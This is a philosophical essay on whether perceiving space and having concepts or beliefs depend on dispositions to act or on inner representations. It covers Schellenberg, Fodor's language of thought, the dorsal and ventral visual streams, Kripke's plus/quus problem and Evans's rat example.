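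Representing one's location requires only the first actuality of the capacity to act. If a friend is holding the woman's arms, she can still see that the cup is within reach, because she knows what it would be to reach for it. (Lifelong paralysis is a harder case.) Schellenberg does not require past movements either, so she requires less than Noë in this respect. But being moved is not enough. She excludes sunflowers, which turn, and the statue on its trolley because they do not know what it would be to act.

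The comparison with English is imperfect, because people have to learn English, while Schellenberg holds that nobody acquires the capacity to act or gets better at it. A creature has this capacity simply because it is an agent, unlike the capacity to lift an arm or play the cello.

This makes it difficult to say what the statue lacks. Suppose it has never been able to move but knows as well as anyone what it would be to reach for a cup. If that knowledge is enough, the statue perceives the cup's shape. Schellenberg comes close to accepting this in her earlier paper, where she considers the suggestion that a perceiver need only imagine being able to act. She grants that this would be enough if it means knowing what it takes to perform a given action.

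A representationalist could then say that this knowledge is itself a representation of possible actions, and that the dispositions depend on it. Schellenberg could reply that the knowledge is not a representation, because representations can be wrong and, on her view, nobody can be right or wrong about what it would be to act. But that claim is plausible only for the bare capacity to act. A woman in strong new glasses can be wrong about how far she would have to reach for her cup, and she seems to need this more specific knowledge to see the cup as near rather than far.

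### Laasik's reply and the capacity view

In *Action and Variation in Perception* (*European Journal of Philosophy*), Laasik (2017) argues that the unification objection and the sentient statue objection together pose a problem for Schellenberg's own view as well as Noë's.

Whatever one makes of Laasik's case, both objections are difficult to use at once. A ball and a box are both visible from other places, so perceiving a thing as visible from elsewhere is not enough to know which of the two it is. Schellenberg could add that people expect a box, but not a ball, to look different from different sides. But then perceiving a box would involve several looks of one object, and she would have to explain how the perceiver combines them, just as Noë does. She could say instead that people are ready to grip a ball and a box differently. That avoids the problem of combining looks, but she would then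 have to explain why a statue could not know which grip would fit without being able to grip anything.

Schellenberg can fairly reply that she only states what is *necessary* for perceiving shape, and that the woman learns which shape a thing has from the side she can see. This protects the two theses, but it also means that they explain much less than how people see the shapes of things. At most, they explain how people see things as having some shape or other that does not depend on where the viewer is standing.

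Laasik (2021) also criticises an argument Schellenberg gave in 2008. Its premise is that perceptual knowledge of a thing's intrinsic properties depends on representing its situation-dependent properties. Her 2007 argument begins from a similar idea. Laasik reformulates the premise using ideas from Edmund Husserl.

Schellenberg's later defences of her position predate both criticisms, so they do not answer them. In *Perceptual Experience and the Capacity to Act*, Schellenberg (2010) calls this position the "capacity view" and argues that self-location and spatial know-how are both necessary. Self-location lets a perceiver abstract from where she happens to be, and spatial know-how lets her perceive things as three-dimensional.

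In 2016, Schellenberg defended the link with action against Christopher Peacocke, who had imagined a conscious creature that never acts by moving its body. It drifts in a liquid, absorbs food as it passes through nutritious regions, and releases chemicals when it nears something with a dangerous shape. Peacocke thinks this creature can perceive shapes and represent places without representing itself. Schellenberg agrees a perceiver need not represent itself, since its map can have a dot that means "here" without meaning "me". She calls such content *de hinc*, from the Latin for "from here". But she denies that a creature could represent space without the capacity to act, and thinks even a creature with no representation of itself can move its body intentionally.

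Schellenberg argues that dispositions to move fix directions such as left and up. This does not show that Peacocke's creature is impossible. The creature has little use for these directions, because it releases the same chemicals whichever side the danger is on. If it can represent things as near or far without representing them as left or right, it has some spatial representation that her argument does not cover.

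## Fodor on representations as the source of behaviour

Schellenberg holds that dispositions to act come before spatial concepts. Jerry Fodor thought that such accounts get the order wrong for any concept. A review of his *LOT 2* (2008) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his claim that "knowing that is prior to knowing how" and his complaint that he still had to repeat it after so many years.

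Fodor's original target was behaviourism, which explains talk about the mind as talk about behaviour and dispositions to behave. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, for much of the twentieth century most philosophers saw behaviourism as the only serious option for anyone who thought the mind is physical. Fodor offered another, on which beliefs and desires are physical states inside a person that cause her behaviour.

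### From wanting a beer to opening the fridge

In "Propositional Attitudes" (1978), Fodor held that an attitude such as belief is a relation to an inner sentence. Klempner (1997), in *A Defense of Intentional Realism*, quotes an earlier version from *The Language of Thought* (1975), where Fodor describes having such an attitude as "being in some computational relation to an internal representation". Fodor calls the language of these sentences Mentalese and treats believing and wanting as different relations to them.

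Klempner points out how literally Fodor means this. Someone with the right brain scanner and enough knowledge of psychology could point to a part of a person's brain and truthfully say, "That's his belief that snow is white", just as one can point to a sentence in a book.

*Psychosemantics* (1987) adds that thinking is a causal process in which some of these representations produce others. Suppose that the woman at the table wants a beer. With sentences of Mentalese in capitals, something like this would happen:

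1. I GET A BEER is among her desires.
2. Among her beliefs are THERE IS BEER IN THE FRIDGE and IF THERE IS BEER IN THE FRIDGE, THEN IF I OPEN THE FRIDGE, I GET A BEER.
3. A mechanism in her brain detects that one belief has the form P and the other has the form IF P, THEN Q. It adds Q to her beliefs, which is IF I OPEN THE FRIDGE, I GET A BEER.
4. Another mechanism matches the end of this new belief with her desire, and produces the intention I OPEN THE FRIDGE.
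5. The intention causes her to get up and open it.

The mechanism in step 3 responds only to the forms of the sentences, as a computer does, so it would work in the same way if they were about milk instead of beer. But whenever the two beliefs it starts from are true, the belief it adds is true as well. Viger (1998), in *Mental Content in a Physical World*, explains that Fodor wanted to show how rational thought could have a place in a physical world of causes and effects. A machine that reasons well by manipulating symbols according to their form shows how this is possible.

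On this account, if the woman gives up drinking, her desire changes and she stays in her chair, but the sentence about the fridge is still among her beliefs.

The five steps leave out how the mechanisms select the relevant beliefs from the many thousands she has. Whether it is sensible to open the fridge could depend on almost any of them, such as her belief that she painted its door an hour ago. Fodor himself raised this difficulty and doubted that anyone knew how to solve it. The review of *LOT 2* lists it as "non-locality".

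### Why the representations must have parts

Fodor's best-known argument for stored beliefs, the argument from productivity, starts from how many things people can think. The woman can think that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer behind the milk in the fridge, that her sister doubts that there is beer behind the milk in the fridge, and so on. Her brain is finite, so it cannot contain a separate ready-made state for each of these thoughts, but a finite stock of words, with rules for combining them, would be enough.

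A sceptic can reply that nobody's capacity to think is unlimited, since people get lost in long sentences and eventually die. According to Klempner, Fodor therefore preferred an argument that does not depend on infinity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a feature of thought that Fodor calls systematicity. A tourist who has memorised whole phrases from a phrase book may be able to say one of these sentences without the other. Native speakers can say both because they understand a sentence through its words and their arrangement. Fodor concludes that thoughts also have parts that can be rearranged. In *Psychosemantics*, he says he can take this last step without further argument "for want of an alternative account".

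There are alternatives to sentences, however. A map that can show the pub to the north of the church can also show the church to the north of the pub, because it too has parts that can change places. Systematicity therefore supports representations with parts, but these need not be sentences. (It is hard to draw a map which shows that either the pub or the church has closed, so sentences may still be the better model for some thoughts.)

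Klempner, a dispositionalist, says that her view is also consistent with systematicity. It is, but that does not mean it explains systematicity. One can imagine a creature with all the dispositions that go with thinking that John loves Mary and none of those that go with thinking that Mary loves John. People are never like this, and the obvious explanation is that the same inner states underlie both sets of dispositions.

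A dispositionalist can accept this explanation if she treats those inner states as the causal basis of the dispositions. Klempner uses an illustration that Dennett took from Fodor, which asks why Wheaties are the breakfast of champions. A dietician might say that they contain vitamins, while a follower of Gilbert Ryle would say that a fair number of champions eat them for breakfast. Both answers can be right. Similarly, inner sentences could cause believers to behave as they do without being what makes them believers. The argument from systematicity supports Fodor's view of what causes behaviour, but does not settle what belief is.

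### Sorting triangles

Fodor also argued directly against explaining concepts by abilities. In *Having Concepts* (2004), he uses "concept pragmatism" for the view that having a concept consists in knowing how to do certain things. In the simplest version, someone has the concept of a tree if she can sort trees from other things and is ready to draw the right inferences about them. For example, if she hears that an old woman swallowed a tree, she will infer that the woman swallowed something vegetable.

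Fodor calls his own view Cartesian. On this view, having the concept of a dog is just being able to think about dogs as dogs. Thinking about a dog is an event, and it can cause a movement the way one billiard ball moves another. Fodor accepts that there are mental dispositions, but he takes them to be dispositions to have thoughts. Proust's character Swann is obsessed with Odette, which largely means that he can't stop thinking about her. His obsession is related to those thoughts as a glass's fragility is to its breaking.

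Fodor argues that the pragmatist's explanation of concepts as abilities to sort is circular. Suppose that all dogs bark and nothing else does. Someone with the concept of a barking thing, but not of a dog, could sort dogs from everything else without a mistake. Asking how she would sort a dog that did not bark could reveal the difference, but no such test works for triangles. Every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, so a person who sorts figures by their angles and a person who sorts them by their sides would agree about every possible figure, though they could be using different concepts, TRIANGLE and TRILATERAL. To show that she has the concept TRIANGLE, a person must sort figures *as triangles*, which Fodor argues she can do only if she already has the concept.

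Daniel Weiskopf and William Bechtel replied in the same year that there is no real circle, and Erenfryd (2021) also argues that the alleged circle is no problem for pragmatism. One way to defend the pragmatist is to look at how people sort partly hidden figures. If someone covers a triangle's corners with tape, a person who counts corners will get stuck but a person who counts sides will carry on, so their dispositions differ after all. Fodor would say that the person who counts corners must represent corners, because he thinks that a criterion guides someone's sorting only if she represents it. But perhaps she can detect corners without having a concept of them, much as Schellenberg's cat can gauge a distance without having a concept of distance.

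The pragmatist can also ask why it matters that only someone with the concept can sort by it. If having the concept just is having the ability, nobody could have one without the other. The account is circular only if we cannot describe the ability without mentioning the concept. The taped corners suggest that we sometimes can, though it is much less clear that we could for BEER.

### Drawing inferences

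Fodor finds a similar circularity in accounts that appeal to inference. Christopher Peacocke proposed that a person has the concept of conjunction, AND, if she finds it compelling to infer "p" from "p and q", "p and q" from "p" together with "q", and so on. She must also find these inferences compelling *because of their form*. Peacocke needs this condition because someone might make the same inferences by reflex or because of a rare disease.

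Fodor asks what "form" means here. If it means logical form, the form includes the word "and", so she must already understand that word. If it means only the arrangement of the symbols, the form does not show her that the inference is valid.

This is a strange objection for Fodor to make, because his own account of thinking suggests an answer. The mechanism that helped the woman get her beer applied a rule for IF without understanding IF. A pragmatist could similarly say that a person has the concept AND if she has a symbol that some mechanism in her brain treats in the right way, and that she would not have to understand the symbol first.

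Fodor has a better objection, about which inferences a person must accept to have a concept. If having the concept BEER required accepting everything one believes about beer, two people who disagreed about whether it goes with curry would have different concepts, and so would not be disagreeing about the same thing. If only some inferences count, the pragmatist must say which. Even the inference from "this is beer" to "this is alcoholic" fails for alcohol-free beer. Fodor agrees with Quine that nobody has found a principled line between what follows from a word's meaning and what people merely believe about the things it applies to.

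### Pet fish

Fodor's other argument about sorting is that concepts combine while abilities to recognise things do not. Nobody can recognise every fish in every condition, so a pragmatist can only require people to recognise good examples in good conditions. A goldfish is a good example of a pet fish, but it is not a particularly good example of a pet, as a dog is, or of a fish, as a trout is. Goldfish are also usually found in bowls, where there are few typical pets or typical fish. Someone could therefore be good at recognising pets and fish but very bad at recognising pet fish. Yet anyone who has the concepts PET and FISH can think about pet fish.

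The same problem arises for inferences. In *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, Horsey (2006) gives the example of someone who believes that black cats are unlucky. This person infers "unlucky" from "black cat", but not from "black" or from "cat".

This argument refutes anyone who says that having any concept, simple or complex, consists in an ability to recognise examples. A more cautious pragmatist could say this only about simple concepts. On her view, having PET and having FISH each require an ability to recognise examples, but having PET FISH requires only having both concepts and understanding that the combination applies to whatever is both a pet and a fish. Fodor could fairly reply that the abilities then do nothing to explain how concepts combine, but she only wanted to explain what it is to have the simple ones.

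In *The Varieties of Reference*, Evans holds that anyone who can think that some object a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for every property G of which she has a conception, and that b is F, for every other object b that she can think about. He calls this the generality constraint. For example, someone who can think that her cup is blue and that her plate is chipped must also be able to think that her cup is chipped. This is close to what Fodor calls systematicity, but Fodor explains it by saying that thoughts are made of inner words, whereas Evans says that a person who has a thought is exercising several abilities together.

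The generality constraint does not by itself answer Fodor's argument about pet fish, because it requires that people be able to recombine their concepts but does not explain how they do it. Evans's view of the abilities involved is more help. He thinks that to think of something as a fish, a person must know what it would be for it to be a fish, which is different from being able to recognise good examples. If she also knows what it would be for it to be a pet, then she knows what it would be for it to be both. Fodor's argument does not apply to abilities of this kind, because they do combine. But it is hard to say what this knowledge consists in without saying that she can think about fish, and then Fodor's charge of circularity applies again.

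The two views are closer here than Fodor's tone suggests. In *Fodor on Concept Possession*, McGinn objects that Fodor's definition is a kind of pragmatism, because being able to think about dogs is an ability. Fodor could concede this and keep most of his view, since the ability to think about dogs is not a disposition to outward behaviour and does not require being good at telling dogs from other animals.

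### What makes a representation mean "cow"

According to Fodor, the concept COW means *cow* because of a lawful connection between something's being a cow and people's thinking COW, not because of people's abilities to sort and infer. Such a connection can hold even when there are no cows around.

The difficulty is explaining how anyone could make a mistake. On a dark night, a horse in a field may cause the woman to think COW. If COW meant whatever causes it, it would mean *cow or horse on a dark night*, so her thought would be true.

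Fodor replies that a horse on a dark night makes her think COW only because cows do. If cows did not make her think COW, horses would not either. But if horses stopped making her think it, perhaps because she had bought a better torch, cows still would. Fodor calls this relation asymmetric dependence, and it is why COW means *cow* and her thought about the horse is a mistake.

Horsey describes a case without this asymmetry. On an imaginary planet, the stuff that people call "water" consists of two chemicals, H₂O and XYZ, which they cannot tell apart. Each chemical would make them think WATER even if the other did not, so their concept would seem to mean *H₂O or XYZ*. The concept JADE may be a real example, since jade can be either of two minerals.

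Horsey points out that the theory cannot explain the concept AND, since the world contains no and-ness to which thoughts might be lawfully connected. Fodor agrees that AND does not get its meaning in this way, but never says how it does.

Triangles are also a problem for Fodor. The same figures would cause TRIANGLE and TRILATERAL, so he accepts that both express the same property. He distinguishes them by their vehicles, the representations themselves, rather than by their content. He distinguishes WATER from H₂O in the same way, since nobody can have the concept H₂O without having the concept HYDROGEN. But if Fodor can appeal to differences inside the head, it is hard to see why a pragmatist can't do the same when two people sort the same figures in different ways.

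Viger argues that no symbol satisfies Fodor's condition. The condition is certainly difficult to apply. Suppose cows stopped making the woman think COW. Whether horses on dark nights would stop too seems to depend on why cows stopped. If every cow changed shape overnight and she no longer recognised them, a horse in the dark might still make her think COW, because it would look like the cows she remembered.

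Fodor's theory relies on tendencies just as his opponents' theories do. Greenberg (2010), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, even groups it with theories on which having a concept is a disposition to achieve something, such as sorting objects correctly. But the tendencies Fodor relies on are tendencies of a representation to be triggered by a property, not of an organism to behave in some way. A woman who thought COW whenever she saw a cow, but never acted on the thought, would still have the concept. Fodor can therefore consistently deny that behaviour gives thoughts their content. But he cannot object to explaining content by tendencies in general, and Saul Kripke's argument that dispositions do not settle what anyone means may also threaten his theory.

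The theory also makes it harder to say that the woman opens the fridge because of what she believes. The mechanisms in her brain respond only to the forms of her inner sentences, while the content of those sentences depends on connections with things outside her head. *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* argues that these two claims are inconsistent, because no internal property is enough to guarantee an external relation. "Inconsistent" may be too strong, since Fodor could reply that form and content need only go together in practice. But her arm would still move because of the sentence's form rather than its content. The view that dispositions settle the content of a neural pattern had the same difficulty, so Fodor has no clear advantage here.

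### Paramecia and crumpled shirts

Many simple systems have states that respond reliably to their surroundings, and Fodor did not want to say that all of them have mental representations. In "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (1986), he tried to say what distinguishes the systems that do. A paramecium is a single-celled organism that lives in water and changes course in response to things such as chemicals or light. Fodor thought it can do this without representing anything. Light intensity is what he calls a nomic property, one that figures in laws of nature, and a suitable detector can respond to it directly.

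People also respond to non-nomic properties, which are properties that do not figure in any law, such as being a crumpled shirt. No detector responds directly to crumpled shirts, so a person who recognises one has to detect other properties, such as its shape and colour, and infer what it is. Fodor thinks she needs representations to do this. On his criterion, a system has mental representations if it can respond selectively to non-nomic properties.

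This criterion excludes the solar panel that follows the sun more cleanly than Evans's requirement of a complex network of connections does. But it fits badly with Fodor's theory of content. If CRUMPLED SHIRT gets its meaning from a lawful connection between crumpled shirts and people's thoughts about them, being a crumpled shirt does figure in a law after all. Fodor could reply that this law does not count because it holds only because people make inferences. He would then have to say which laws do count, without assuming that we already know which systems make inferences.

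Fodor's criterion also has an odd consequence for the woman who hears a sound to her left. She certainly has representations by this criterion, since she can recognise a crumpled shirt, but turning her head does not seem to require one. The laws of acoustics connect the sound's direction with the delay between its reaching one ear and the other, so a simple detector could use the delay to turn her head. Fodor has a much better case with her belief about the beer, because no law of nature connects beer being in a fridge with a woman getting up from a table.

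## Arguments and cases that test the direction of dependence

Evans has the better case about the sound, and Fodor about the beer. But both argue mostly from ordinary examples, in which what a person represents matches what she is ready to do. Cases in which the two don't seem to match are a better test of which depends on the other.

### Paralysis

Suppose that an injury leaves the woman at the table unable to turn, point or lean. If sounds seem to her to come from somewhere only because she is ready to do these things, they should no longer seem to come from anywhere. But if she was ready to do them because she represented where the sounds were, she should still represent where they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people who can act in very few ways seem to perceive space normally. The simplest version of the view that dispositions come first is therefore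 false.

A defender might say that the injury only masks her dispositions, as a friend would by holding her head still. But David Lewis held that all dispositions are intrinsic to the things that have them, which makes the two cases look different. The woman still has everything inside her that she needs to turn her head while her friend holds it, but not when her spinal cord is severed, just as a torch with a cut wire lacks what it needs to light up.

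But the battery in the broken torch can still supply a current, and Grush makes a similar point about the brain. On his basis function model, the relevant dispositions lie in the cortex, which turns sensory and postural signals into activities that can guide any movement. Damage to the brain stem or spinal cord need not affect these dispositions. Grush had already written in 1998 that a red light can look as if it is up there to someone whose eyes and body are paralysed, provided her experience presents the light as something on which she could use her skills.

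An old observation supports him up to a point. When people whose eyes cannot move try to look to one side, the whole scene seems to shift to that side. Neither the eyes nor the image on the retina has moved, so the command to move must have changed where things seem to be. But Hermann von Helmholtz, who drew attention to this, thought that the brain uses the command to work out where the eyes are pointing. If the eyes had turned to that side and the image had stayed the same, the scene must have moved that way too. Fodor could accept all of this, since on Helmholtz's account the brain works out one direction from another.

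*Skill theory v2.0* (Grush 2007) offers the model as an account of what these dispositions are, but the cortical state also fits what most people mean by a representation. It varies with the direction of the sound, guides what the woman does and can be wrong, as when an echo misleads her. Grush can agree that the state is a representation and still insist that it is about the left only because of the movements it prepares.

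A further injury might destroy the weights that turn the cortical activities into movements but spare the activities. Whether Grush can keep even this claim depends on what he says about that case. If he says that sounds would no longer seem to come from any direction, he makes a bold prediction that spinal injuries do not test, because they leave the weights intact. He could say instead that the activities would keep their content because suitable weights *would* turn them into movements. But then the woman no longer has to be disposed to do anything. Her brain only has to be in a state that could be useful for action, as almost any good representation of direction could be. The encyclopedia's summary of his reply fits this weaker claim better, since it requires only that the activities be suitable for producing a movement if the weights are applied.

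Lifelong paralysis would be a more revealing case than a recent injury. On Grush's model the cortex has to learn its basis functions, and it is unclear how it could learn the right ones for movements the person has never made.

### Separate systems for seeing and acting

Some brain injuries separate sight from action. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale think people have two visual systems. The dorsal stream, which runs from the primary visual cortex to the back of the parietal cortex, controls movements. The ventral stream, which runs from the same area to the lower part of the temporal lobe, produces conscious sight. If what people see depends on what they are disposed to do, someone who has lost every disposition to act on the position of objects should not be able to see normally where those objects are. If the dispositions depend on representations instead, that person's sight could still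 be normal.

The most famous patient in this research, D.F., has damage to her ventral stream. Briscoe (2009), in *Egocentric Spatial Representation in Action and Perception*, reports that she cannot tell a circle from a triangle, say whether a pencil in front of her is upright or level, or copy a simple line drawing. But when she reaches out to put a card through a slot, she turns her hand to the correct angle on the way. She also opens her hand to suit the size of what she is picking up, catches thrown objects, and walks around obstacles as confidently as people with normal sight.

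D.F. is a counterexample to J. G. Taylor's view that perceiving just is being ready to act. Her case also counts against the view that the right activities in the parietal cortex are enough for spatial experience, because that part of her brain still guides her hand to the slot. But it is consistent with Evans's claim, which was only that spatial experience requires dispositions to act, since D.F. has the dispositions without the experience. Evans expected such cases. He cited blindsight, in which people respond correctly to things they say they cannot see, and thought that evolution could have linked the senses to behaviour long before there were any conscious subjects.

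Patients with optic ataxia, which results from damage to the dorsal stream, are a harder case for Evans because they see well but reach badly. They may miss an object at the edge of their vision by a few centimetres, and they are slow to correct a reach when the target jumps. Briscoe replies that they have lost very little. They can usually reach accurately for a still object they are looking at, they move their eyes and heads normally, and they walk without difficulty. Some do not always notice that anything is wrong. A counterexample would have to be someone who saw space normally but could not turn towards, approach or follow things at all. The paralysed woman comes close, but her cortex may still prepare the movements.

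Milner and Goodale also use an illusion to argue that conscious sight does not represent space from the perceiver's own position. A disc surrounded by small circles looks larger than a disc of the same size surrounded by large ones. In 1995 Aglioti and colleagues built this display with thin solid discs. The illusion altered the gap between finger and thumb by 2.5 millimetres when people showed how big a disc looked, but altered the widest opening of the hand by only 1.6 millimetres when they reached for it. Milner and Goodale conclude that conscious sight represents things relative to their neighbours, while the hand is guided by their actual size and their position relative to the body.

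Briscoe thinks that seeing and grasping both represent things from the perceiver's position, and that both average several cues to depth, which also affect how big a thing seems, but weight them differently. Suppose, using invented sizes, that a disc is 30 millimetres wide and that the view from two eyes gives its width correctly, but the surrounding circles suggest 35. If sight weights the two kinds of cue equally, the disc looks 32.5 millimetres wide. If a quick grasp gives the circles 32 per cent of the weight, the hand prepares for 31.6. The different weights thus produce the two effects that Aglioti's team found, even if seeing and grasping use the same frame of reference.

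His explanation also fits some results that are hard to reconcile with a strict division into two systems. The illusion fully affects grasping when people use one eye, when they reach for the disc a moment after it has disappeared, or when they use the left hand, even if they are left-handed. Several experiments also found no difference between the illusion's effects on seeing and grasping.

Briscoe makes a good case that the evidence is consistent with a constitutive link between sight and action, meaning that being able to act is part of what it is to see where things are. But he has not shown that the link exists. Fodor would also expect sight and reaching to share a single way of representing space, if one representation guides both.

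One can also accept the two systems and look for the link elsewhere. According to *Knowing What We Can Do*, visual experience consists in practical knowledge of which goals and projects one is in a position to pursue, and the details of movement matter only indirectly. This plausibly describes what D.F. has lost. She can post the card but cannot use the look of the slot to decide where to post it. However, knowing what one can do is very similar to representing it, so a defender of this view has moved closer to Fodor's position.

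### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) is about meaning, but it applies to any attempt to explain content by dispositions. Suppose the woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, quus. The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit quus as well as plus, so if she wants to keep using the word as before, perhaps she should say 5.

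Kripke accepts that the sceptic is wrong about her, but asks what makes him wrong. The obvious answer is that she was disposed to say 125 all along. This deals with quus as the sceptic first defined it. But some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so the sceptic can redefine quus to agree with plus for every pair of numbers she could add and to give 5 for the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* explain that she has no disposition to answer the longest sums, rather than one that nobody knows.

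She may also be disposed to make mistakes. If she tends to forget to carry the 1, she will add 8 and 7, write down 5, add 6 and 5, and answer 115. If her dispositions settle what she means, she seems to mean some unusual function for which 115 is the correct answer, and she has not made a mistake.

The best reply to the first problem appeals to how she adds. Each column has 100 possible pairs of digits, with or without a 1 to carry, so she needs only 200 small dispositions, plus dispositions to move one column left and to stop when no columns remain. These cover whole numbers of any length. She would die before finishing a sum with a trillion columns, but her death would only prevent her from exercising the dispositions, as packing prevents a fragile glass from breaking. To be disposed to follow the sceptic's function instead, she would need something in her that counted the columns she had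 done and made her change her method, and she has nothing that does this.

Mistakes are harder to deal with. Jared Warren proposes that a speaker's dispositions in normal conditions, when nothing interferes with her thinking, determine what she means. These dispositions must also be general, so that she gives the same answer in the overwhelming majority of situations, and stable, so that the share of other answers shrinks toward zero as she repeats the calculation. If she only occasionally forgets to carry the 1, 125 passes these tests and 115 is a mistake.

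Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, finds a gap in the condition about repeated tries. His example is a function that gives 5 on every prime-numbered try and the sum on all others. Primes make up 25 of the first 100 tries but only 1,229 of the first 10,000, and their share keeps falling towards zero. Someone who always answers 125 therefore departs from this function in a vanishing share of cases, and by Warren's test she could mean either it or addition. Warren could reply that addition fits all her answers while the strange function fits only most of them, but people who make mistakes do not fit addition perfectly either. Berg also reports an objection from Andrea Guardo, who asks why the dispositions a person has when sober, rather than those she has when drunk, should settle what she means. Answering that she adds correctly when sober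 would be circular. Warren appeals instead to the conditions in which human minds evolved, which avoids the circle but does not obviously settle what the person means by "plus".

The problem of mistakes also arises for perception. Someone with optic ataxia may see a cup where it is but reach to one side of it. Evans can say that she is still disposed to look at and walk to the right place, and that these dispositions outnumber her disposition to reach to the wrong one. But he then has to explain why the more numerous dispositions should take precedence, much as Warren has to explain why the dispositions people have when sober should.

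None of this shows that representations come first. Suppose the woman has a symbol PLUS in her language of thought, or a general rule for addition written in her brain. The sceptic will ask what makes the symbol stand for plus, or the rule a rule for adding, and Kripke anticipates this move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) quotes Paul Boghossian's point that the argument applies to anything with content, whether or not it is mental. If Fodor answers that PLUS gets its meaning from the mechanism that works through the columns, he gives the dispositionalist's reply. Asymmetric dependence would not help much, because sums do not cause thoughts the way cows do.

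### The causal basis

The reply about columns relies on the steps inside the woman as well as on her answers, which raises the question of what produces those steps. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson held in 1982 that every disposition has a causal basis, which alone causes the resulting behaviour. If representations come first, the basis of the woman's disposition to turn left should be about the left whether or not it would make her turn. If dispositions come first, the basis is merely a state of her brain apart from what it would make her do.

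A state can be the causal basis of a disposition without being a representation. The bonds between the molecules of a glass, for example, are the basis of its fragility, but they do not represent anything. If the basis of a disposition is a representation, this seems to support Fodor, because the representation produces the behaviour while the disposition does nothing. But it follows only that the *vehicle* produces the behaviour, and we still have to ask what gives this basis its content.

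The argument also threatens Fodor's view. If a pattern of activity in the woman's brain is enough to turn her head, then the fact that the pattern is about the left seems to be no more a cause of the movement than the disposition is. Fodor could reply, as Schaffer does about rocks and windows, that an effect can have more than one sufficient cause. But then the disposition could be a cause too.

Some dispositionalists would not accept the test. Owens (2014) argues that to have a belief or desire is just to be disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways, and that it is a mistake to treat the mind as a causal system. On this view, brain scientists can discover why the woman's head turned without learning anything about what it is to believe. This position is consistent, but it leaves it a mystery why people who know what someone believes are so good at predicting what she will do.

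### Whether the two directions fit together

Dispositions could determine what a state is about while the state itself causes the behaviour. Grush comes close to this view when he says that a brain state can have content because it helps implement a skill. This sounds circular, since a state is about the left because of what it would cause, and it causes a turn to the left.

A door key shows why this need not be circular. A piece of metal is the key to the woman's front door because it would open that door, and it would open the door because of its shape. We can explain how it turns the lock without first knowing that it is the key to that door. Similarly, we can explain how the neural state turns the woman's head without mentioning what the state is about.

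The explanation would be truly circular if nobody could describe the dispositions without mentioning their content. Grush is at some risk of this, because the dispositions he has in mind settle how the woman would do whatever she decides to do. If she decides to face the sound or move away from it, her decision already seems to be about a place. To avoid this, he would have to describe these decisions in terms of the actual directions of her movements, which is possible for turning her head but much harder for fetching a beer from the kitchen.

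The example of the key also helps with the worry that content explains nothing on this view. Saying that the door opened because she used the right key is not very informative, but it does imply that she did not force the lock and that the same key will work tomorrow. Saying that she turned because she heard the sound on her left is more informative, because it places the movement in a pattern from which we can also infer where she would point and which way she would lean. Fodor also wants the content to be there before the pattern, so that it can explain why the pattern exists.

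### Representations without any possible action

The two sides still disagree about whether a state could represent something without any link to a possible action. Fodor thinks it could, since a woman could think COW whenever she saw a cow and never act on the thought. Evans, Grush and Schellenberg disagree, at least about perceived space.

Films seem to be a counterexample to accounts that explain spatial perception in terms of possible actions. Goodale and Milner point out that people easily see where things in a film are in relation to one another. In Briscoe's example, viewers of *The Thin Man* see that the dog is peeking out from under the bed, although they can neither reach it nor say in which direction it lies from their seats. Briscoe answers that viewers take up the camera's position without thinking about it, and see where things would be for someone standing there. This is plausible,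 but it stretches the idea of a possible action a long way. The viewer has no disposition to pat the dog. At most she knows how she would have to move if she were somewhere else, and Fodor could say that this knowledge depends on her representing where the dog is.

Grush invented a case that narrows the disagreement. A man called Fourier feels a slow electrical pulse under his hand as steady warmth, and a faster pulse as greater warmth. He can reliably tell whether there is a pulse and how fast it is, but he cannot nod in time with it. Grush thinks Fourier does not feel the pulse *as* pulsing, because when we feel a pulse, part of what we feel is that we could tap along with it.

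Grush may well be right about Fourier's experience. But the warmth varies with the pulse and would mislead Fourier if someone heated the electrode, so on a broad definition it represents the pulse. If so, action matters to *how* people perceive some things, but a creature that couldn't act on those things could still represent them in another way. Evans could accept this, because he was trying to explain what makes a sound seem to be on the left, not what makes any state a representation. Fodor could accept it too, but he would have to give up the idea that content never depends on knowing how to do things.

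### From perception to belief

Even if Grush's verdict on Fourier is right, there is a reason not to extend it to belief. Someone who reads "60 beats per minute" on a heart monitor can come to believe that her heart beats once a second. This is the same belief she would have formed by feeling her pulse, although the display does not enable her to nod in time with her heart. The skill that Grush treats as part of the experience is therefore not part of the belief.

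Position also limits action in a way that most beliefs do not. The woman's belief about the fridge guides where she goes if she wants a beer, but not how she moves. If she is writing a shopping list instead, the same belief leads her to leave beer off it. A dispositionalist about belief must therefore appeal to much more varied dispositions, including dispositions to say things and to draw conclusions, and cannot use Evans's argument to show that these dispositions are prior to belief.

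People can also have beliefs about things they only half understand. Greenberg argues that a person can believe something involving a concept without being disposed to use it correctly, provided she is answerable to a standard for its use. For example, a patient may believe he has a hernia while being wrong about what a hernia is, and he would accept his doctor's correction. It is much harder to imagine someone to whom a sound seems to be on the left although nothing in her brain is disposed to treat it as being there.

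Fodor cannot simply extend his conclusions from one case to the other either. Even if the woman hears the sound on her left because a pattern in her cortex represents it as coming from there, it does not follow that a sentence about beer is stored in her brain while she is at work. The pattern lasts about as long as the sound, whereas she may believe for a week that there is beer in the fridge without thinking about it.

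## Belief as a cluster of dispositions

Dispositionalists hold that believing there is beer in the fridge just is being disposed to fetch a beer, to offer one to a guest and so on. But many things have dispositions without believing anything. Gareth Evans suggested what is special about a believer's dispositions in a paper about language.

### The rat and the poison

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Evans describes a rat that gets sick from a certain food and afterwards avoids anything like it. He thinks it is only a manner of speaking, though a natural one, to say that the rat believes the food is poisonous. In *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, Wright (1986) explains that Evans thinks this because ascribing the belief adds nothing to saying that the food once made the rat sick and that the rat now avoids it.

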